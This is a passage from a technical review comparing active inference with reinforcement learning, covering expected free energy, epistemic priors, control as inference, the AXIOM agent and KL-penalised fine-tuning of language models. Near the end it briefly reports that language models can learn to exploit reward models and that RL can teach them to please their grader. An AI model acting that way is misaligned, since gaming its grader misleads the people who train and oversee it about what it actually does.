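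When one option pays out 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the worse option about 10% of the time, although they would earn more by never choosing it. Millidge and colleagues propose that such people are minimising a divergence, and that the extra exploration may help them when the environment changes. This explanation requires particular preferences. Someone who chooses the better option 90% of the time gets paid 82% of the time. If their preferences concern only payment, this behaviour minimises the divergence when their preferred probability of payment is 0.82. If that probability were 0.9 or more, they would minimise the divergence by always choosing the better option.

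### The dark room

The origin of the exploratory term matters for an old objection that agents who avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone revived this objection in 2020. Seth, Millidge and colleagues replied in *Curious Inferences* that leaving the room raises prediction error for a while but lowers it in the long run. In formal terms, they said, agents minimise EFE, and its information gain term leads them to leave the room.

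This reply relies on the term at issue. Seth and colleagues wrote that epistemic terms "arise naturally out of the mathematical formalism", and in the same passage cited the preprint of *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which three of the four had written. The look-or-not example shows how the term affects an agent's choice. If we add a dark room that always returns the same one of the two observations, its score is 0.69 under all three objectives. An FEF agent is then indifferent between the dark room, random observations and looking. A FEEF agent leaves the dark room but is indifferent between random observations and looking. Only an EFE agent leaves in order to learn.

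In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone objected that the reply gives no time horizon, so it can accommodate almost any behaviour. They added that long-term prediction does not explain why people replay a favourite song or why a terminally ill patient takes a last trip. Another common reply, which does not rely on information gain, is that organisms expect to be fed and warm, so an empty room soon surprises them. Sun and Firestone argued that this merely reintroduces desires as optimistic predictions. The objection matters little to an engineer, who writes the preferences into the agent openly, but it is more serious for anyone who hopes to derive all behaviour from the avoidance of surprise.

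### Exploration from epistemic priors

Researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology have also worked on the mathematical problem, and in 2025 they released a preliminary version of their solution. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, kept variational free energy as the objective and changed the model. They multiplied it by a preference distribution and by three further factors, which they call epistemic priors. These factors favour

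- plans that could lead to many different states
- states that produce predictable observations
- observations that would change the agent's beliefs about unknown parameters.

With these additions, the variational free energy is the sum of the average EFE of the agent's plans, a complexity penalty for departing from the original model, and a constant.

They tested the priors in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue elsewhere that reveals which arm. Over 200 episodes, the agent with epistemic priors always visited the cue and found the reward. Two agents without them never visited the cue and succeeded 48% and 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. In DoorKey, a larger task in which an agent with a narrow field of view has to find a key and unlock a door, the agent with the priors and one that planned without them both succeeded in 89% of episodes. The agent without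 the priors came across the key and door while moving around, so it did not need a separate incentive to look for them.

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, then argued that epistemic priors alone do not amount to planning. An agent that infers its actions by assuming it will reach its goal may also infer good luck, for instance that a slippery floor will carry it the right way. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues had derived a correction for this in 2024, which adds the entropy of the actions given the states to the objective. Nuijten and colleagues combined it with the corrections that the epistemic priors imply, and tested the result in three grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes each:

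- In Frozen Lake, the agent has to avoid hidden holes, and can switch on a scan that makes its sensors almost perfect from then on.
- In RockSample, it can check three rocks from a distance, sample those it thinks are good, or leave for a fixed reward.
- In Wumpus World, it looks for gold among pits and a monster, and a scan sharpens its readings of the neighbouring squares for one step.

| Corrections to the objective | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
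|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning only | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning and state transitions | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier method, without information gain about parameters | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| All | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In RockSample, the fully corrected agent collected 98.7% of the good rocks, while all the others walked straight to the exit. The earlier method did well only in Frozen Lake, where scanning makes a lasting improvement to the sensors and so gives clearer observations. In the other two worlds, a scan or check is useful for what it reveals about the layout or the rocks. The results are good evidence that the information gain term produces useful exploration. They are weaker evidence for the planning correction, since every row but the first includes it and it added fewer than five percentage points on its own, so the case for it rests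 mainly on the derivation.

An agent must also be able to use what it finds. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, tested this in the Reactivity Maze, where the agent can take a safe reward of 0.33 or try for one of two goals. The right goal gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives −1. A cue identifies the right goal but leaves the agent at a random location. With epistemic priors, the agent visited the cue in all 100 episodes and reached the right goal in 98. When Nuijten and de Vries made its planned actions independent of future states and the goal's identity, it still visited the cue every time but reached the right goal only once. A planner without epistemic priors, whose actions could depend on both, never visited the cue and reached the right goal in 44 episodes.

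That last planner averaged −0.12 when it could have had 0.33 for certain, so it maximised reward poorly. Its plans let later actions depend on the goal's identity even when it had not seen the cue, which probably made the cue look unnecessary. None of the three papers includes a planner that maximises reward while tracking how its own beliefs will change. Such planners are standard for problems with hidden states, and Smith and Simmons introduced RockSample in 2004 to test one. A planner of this kind would check a rock without any bonus, because a good reading makes sampling worthwhile and a bad one lets it avoid a penalty. The comparisons therefore show that epistemic priors help agents that would otherwise ignore the future use of information, but not that useful exploration requires such priors.

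The Eindhoven work answers part of the 2020 objection. It derives the EFE from ordinary variational free energy, so a single kind of inference can cover both perception and planning. But exploration enters through the priors, which Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge they constructed so that the EFE would appear. These priors are also unusual because they depend on the beliefs that the inference produces, so the algorithm has to solve for both together.

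The same construction works for any cost, because multiplying a model by exp(−cost) adds the average cost to its variational free energy. Reversing the sign of information gain would produce an agent that avoids learning, and that agent would also minimise variational free energy. The question of why an agent should minimise EFE therefore becomes why its model should contain epistemic priors, which the free energy principle does not settle. A practical reason to include them is that information tends to be useful in an uncertain environment, which is also why RL researchers add exploration bonuses.

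## 2020 to 2026: how far active inference differs from reinforcement learning, and what follows for agent design

Information gain is the most visible difference between the objectives of active inference and RL. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) looked for other differences in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* by writing active inference in the same notation as control as inference, the approach that derives RL algorithms from Bayesian inference. They found that the two frameworks differ mainly in where the agent's goals enter its model.

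### Two ways to put goals into a model

An agent cannot choose actions using a model that only describes the world, so something has to bias its inference towards good actions. Control as inference does this by adding an "optimality" variable, which at each time step is 1 with probability e^r and 0 otherwise, where r is the reward, scaled so that it is never above zero. The agent assumes that the variable is 1 at every step and infers which actions would explain that. Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes, with rewards of 0 and −2, and starts with no preference between them. The probabilities of optimality are 1 and about 0.14, so Bayes' rule gives the routes probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

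Active inference biases the model's existing distribution over observations instead of adding a variable. For instance, it can make p\*(o) proportional to e^r(o), so that rewarding observations become probable.

If the agent chooses between policies and its rewards depend only on its observations, each framework gives it a quantity to minimise:

control-as-inference objective = −(average reward) + average entropy of q(o | s)

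EFE = −(average of ln p\*(o)) − information gain

The derivation of the control-as-inference objective also produces a term that measures how far the agent's predicted states depart from its model of the dynamics. Millidge and colleagues remove this term by making the predictions match the model. Otherwise the agent would plan as if it could change the dynamics in its favour, and would take too many risks. If the agent chooses an action for each state instead of a fixed sequence, the active inference and control-as-inference objectives gain the same extra term, which usually amounts to a bonus for keeping actions random.

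Millidge and colleagues concluded that active inference explores in order to learn, whereas control as inference explores only through random actions. They also wrote that only control as inference penalises noisy observations. But the EFE contains that penalty too, because information gain is the entropy of the predicted observations minus the noise. With exact posteriors,

EFE = control-as-inference objective − entropy of q(o | π) + a constant.

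Active inference therefore adds a preference for varied observations, which is also what separates a divergence objective from an evidence objective. The look-or-not example shows the effect. If both observations have a reward of 0, the agent prefers them equally, and the scores are:

| Objective (lower is better) | Look | Random observation | Dark room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control as inference | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
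| EFE | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Both agents avoid the random observations. The control-as-inference agent is indifferent between looking and sitting in the dark room, since neither involves noise, while the EFE agent looks.

Millidge and colleagues also derived a version of active inference that puts the bias in the likelihood, p(o | s), instead of in the distribution over observations. This removed the information gain term and made the objective the same as that of control as inference for an agent that sees the full state. So whether an agent is curious can depend on which part of the model encodes its goal.

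The drawback of that choice is that an active inference agent's model predicts that the agent's preferences will come true, which is why the 2017 temperature agent misjudged the temperature. Control as inference avoids this by keeping an accurate model of the world separate from the goals.

Most of the other differences are matters of convention. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* notes that control as inference usually assumes that the agent sees the full state and chooses one action at a time, while active inference usually assumes hidden states and whole sequences of actions. It adds that one can rewrite either framework in the other's form. Other researchers reached similar conclusions in the same year. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent of active inference from optimal control with hidden states. *The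 Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) identifies one published version of active inference as a special case of control as inference. It also raises the question of whether designers should state preferences as a desired distribution at all, since control as inference does not need one. By 2026 some papers, such as *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), introduced active inference as a form of control as inference without arguing for the classification.

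### A co-author's reassessment

Millidge began his doctorate hoping that active inference would fix some of RL's shortcomings. Looking back in 2024, he judged the two so close that one could regard RL methods as a subset of active inference. Algorithms from each can be used in the other, so active inference has nothing unique that would improve performance on practical tasks.

He also came to think that his early question, whether active inference could scale to larger problems, had been misguided. The first agents were confined to small grid worlds because their models were tables of discrete probabilities, which the theory does not require. Once he and his colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks, as deep RL does, the agents performed about as well as deep RL agents. He still thinks that divergence objectives explain where information gain comes from, but he sees no particular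 practical advantage in using them over adding an exploration bonus to RL when a task needs one.

Within their limited scope, the 2020 experiments support this judgement, because an RL agent could have used the same exploration bonus. However, the near-equivalence is between objectives, and two agents with the same objective can learn at very different speeds if their models differ. Millidge himself thinks structured models, and ways of fitting them other than gradient descent, deserve more work, although he notes that neural networks have so far scaled better.

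### AXIOM: an agent with built-in assumptions about objects

At VERSES, Buckley, Heins, Tschantz and others have made the case for such models with an agent called AXIOM, which they describe in *AXIOM* (2025). It learns to play simple video games from the pixels on the screen, without neural networks. Its world model consists of four mixture models, each of which treats data as coming from one of several simple distributions:

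- The slot model assigns every pixel to an object, which it represents by a position, a colour and a size.
- The identity model sorts objects into types by colour and shape, so that what the agent learns about one object applies to others like it.
- The transition model holds a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding, that all objects share.
- The recurrent model predicts which motion comes next and what reward will follow, from the object's state, its nearest neighbour and the agent's action.

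AXIOM learns from one frame at a time and does not store old frames for retraining. If no existing component explains new data well enough, the model adds one. Every 500 frames, it tries merging pairs of components in the recurrent model and keeps a merge if predictions of reward and motion do not get worse. For example, after missing a ball at several points along the bottom of the screen, it can merge these events into a general prediction that a ball at the bottom brings a penalty.

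To choose an action, AXIOM simulates 512 policies of 32 steps, three times each. It scores them by predicted reward plus 0.1 times information gain, discounting later steps slightly. The paper calls this expected free energy, but in RL terms it is a reward plus an exploration bonus whose weight the designer has to set.

The VERSES team tested AXIOM on ten games of their own, the Gameworld 10k benchmark, which allows 10,000 steps of play per game. Each object is a single-coloured shape that follows a continuous path and interacts with others only occasionally. The reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The baselines were BBF, a model-free agent known for learning from little data, and DreamerV3, which learns a world model with neural networks. The table gives the total reward, averaged over ten runs. The last three columns show AXIOM without information gain, without merging, and with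 the designer setting the distance at which objects count as interacting.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | No information gain | No merging | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 | −87 | −76 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 34 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 | −34 | −18 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 | −67 | −22 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 | 165 | 234 |
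| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 | 141 | 209 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 | 45 | 189 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 | 48 | 231 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 | 197 | 192 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 | −45 | −38 |

AXIOM had the highest average score of the three agents in six games and tied for the highest in two. It came last in Cross and Drive, although the paper describes it as better or on par in every game. Its lead in Gold and Hunt is very large. In Hunt, BBF scored about as much after 100,000 steps as AXIOM had after 10,000, while DreamerV3 made no measurable progress. In Gold, both baselines eventually learned but stayed below AXIOM's level. AXIOM is also smaller, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters against 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

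Removing information gain raised the average score in eight of the ten games, so it does not explain these results. Except in Cross and Drive, the changes are within the spread between runs. In Cross, where the player must cross a busy road, the version without information gain stopped trying to cross after a few collisions and so avoided further penalties. The full agent kept running into cars because collisions were informative at first. The higher score in Cross therefore does not reflect better play. The limit of 10,000 steps also leaves little time for exploration to improve scores. The VERSES team expect information gain to matter more in games where rewards are hard to find, but they have not tested this.

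The built-in assumptions probably explain much more. The games consist of the kind of objects that AXIOM's model assumes, whereas the baselines have to learn to identify objects. Adding one more piece of knowledge, the interaction distance, raised the average in nine games. Merging was crucial in Gold and Hunt, where the player moves freely in two dimensions and has to apply what it learns in one place to others. But the paper includes no RL agent with the same object model, so we can't tell how much of AXIOM's performance comes from its assumptions and how much from its Bayesian learning. The VERSES team acknowledge that they hand-engineered the assumptions, and hope that later agents will infer them from data, as more complex games such as Minecraft would require.

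Readable models are also easier to correct. When the experimenters changed the colours of all objects halfway through a game, AXIOM often treated them as new objects and its score dropped for a while. Because colour is an explicit variable in the model, the experimenters could make the agent identify objects by shape alone, which prevented the drop in games where shape was enough to tell them apart. It is much harder to find what to change in a neural network.

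Buckley also co-wrote a technical note with Friston and others, *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (2025), on learning goal-directed behaviour from scratch. The agent builds a discrete model directly from its observations, then simplifies it until it contains paths that link goal states and avoid undesirable ones. It can then follow these paths, instead of learning a value for each state as many RL agents do. The note illustrates the method with a small arcade game.

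### Aiming at a spread of outcomes

The choice of objective also affects what a capable agent ends up doing, because an agent with a divergence objective aims at a spread of outcomes rather than the single highest-scoring one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) applied this idea to language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Developers often fine-tune these models with RL to write texts that people rate highly. A model that purely maximises reward ends up producing only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a weight β times the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original. The best model under this objective gives each text a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β). This is Bayes' rule with the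 original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. For example, if the original model gives two texts probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 1, the new probabilities are about 0.60 and 0.40, whereas pure reward maximisation gives 0 and 1. Korbak and colleagues add that some methods that minimise a divergence without RL work about as well, so they attribute the standard method's success to the divergence.

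This view usefully separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Developers can retrain the model or leave it unchanged and filter its outputs. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same equivalence to simulate RL for language-model agents treated as black boxes. The penalty may matter less than the theory suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early, and at a given distance from the original model it brings a higher measured reward but no more of what people actually want.

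Millidge has suggested that a Bayesian treatment of goals could also make agents safer. He thinks an agent pursues a badly specified goal to extremes because it is too certain of that goal. An agent with calibrated uncertainty about what its goal should be would have less reason to sacrifice everything else to one interpretation.

A wrong preference distribution does as much harm as a wrong reward. If the second text in the example above were harmful but the reward model mistakenly gave it a 5, the target distribution would give it a probability of about 0.97, and a better optimiser would only match that target more closely. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is always a proxy, which language models can learn to exploit. Uncertainty about goals helps only if the agent gives enough weight to the right ones, and neither active inference nor RL guarantees that. In *Measuring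 Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues found that RL can teach language models to please their grader. The active inference papers discussed here do not test whether their objectives avoid this.

In the comments on *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Jeff Beck proposed obtaining the preferences from people. He suggested recording how people act in some area and what results, then training an agent to match the distributions of both by minimising the FEEF, the objective of the 2020 agent. To improve on human results without drastic actions, one could slightly shift the distribution of outcomes while keeping that of actions fixed. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who wrote the post, replied that many important human actions, such as deciding what to think about, are invisible. An agent that invents something new also has to produce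 outcomes that no record contains. Given these objections, the proposal seems to suit routine decisions better than research.

### Whether the description helps anyone

*Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023) mainly argues against describing systems in this way at all. Byrnes argues that saying a thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and makes the prediction come true doesn't help anyone work out what happens if the spring sticks, or if two thermostats must both switch on before the heater does. Anyone who thinks of it as a feedback controller can answer easily. He makes the same point about an imaginary lizard whose brain runs an RL algorithm, with a reward for warm surroundings when the lizard feels cold and for cool ones when it feels hot. Someone who knows the algorithm and the reward can predict what the lizard will do, and gains nothing by adding that it "predicts"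 a constant body temperature.

Roman Leventov's *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) defends active inference as a general vocabulary. He argues that safety researchers need concepts that apply to any AI architecture, because nobody knows which one future systems will have. "Reward" suits RL agents, but under active inference "goals are just beliefs about the future", whatever the agent's design. Leventov adds that active inference includes a common form of RL as a limiting case. Byrnes had asked for a claim about the brain that is easier to make in active inference terms, and Leventov answers with a 2022 experiment that Kagan and colleagues designed using the theory, in which cultured neurons appeared to learn a version of the game Pong within five minutes.

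In the later discussion, Leventov conceded that an exact account of an agent's algorithm is more precise when one is available. That account is therefore preferable for agents like the imaginary lizard. The general vocabulary might still help with unfamiliar systems, but Leventov gave no example in the reply of a safety problem solved with it. Beck made the more practical suggestion that someone who knows the reward should use RL, while active inference is useful to someone who has only a record of behaviour and wants to infer both the beliefs and the goals behind it.

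Byrnes also thinks active inference mixes an agent's beliefs with its desires. He argues that the two need separate ways of updating, since an agent should not believe something because it wants it to be true. That is a fair criticism of the 2017 temperature agent, whose estimate of the temperature shifted towards its target. It applies less to the 2020 agent and to AXIOM, which learn their world models from what they observe and score rewards separately. In this respect, both are more like model-based RL agents than like the 2017 agent.
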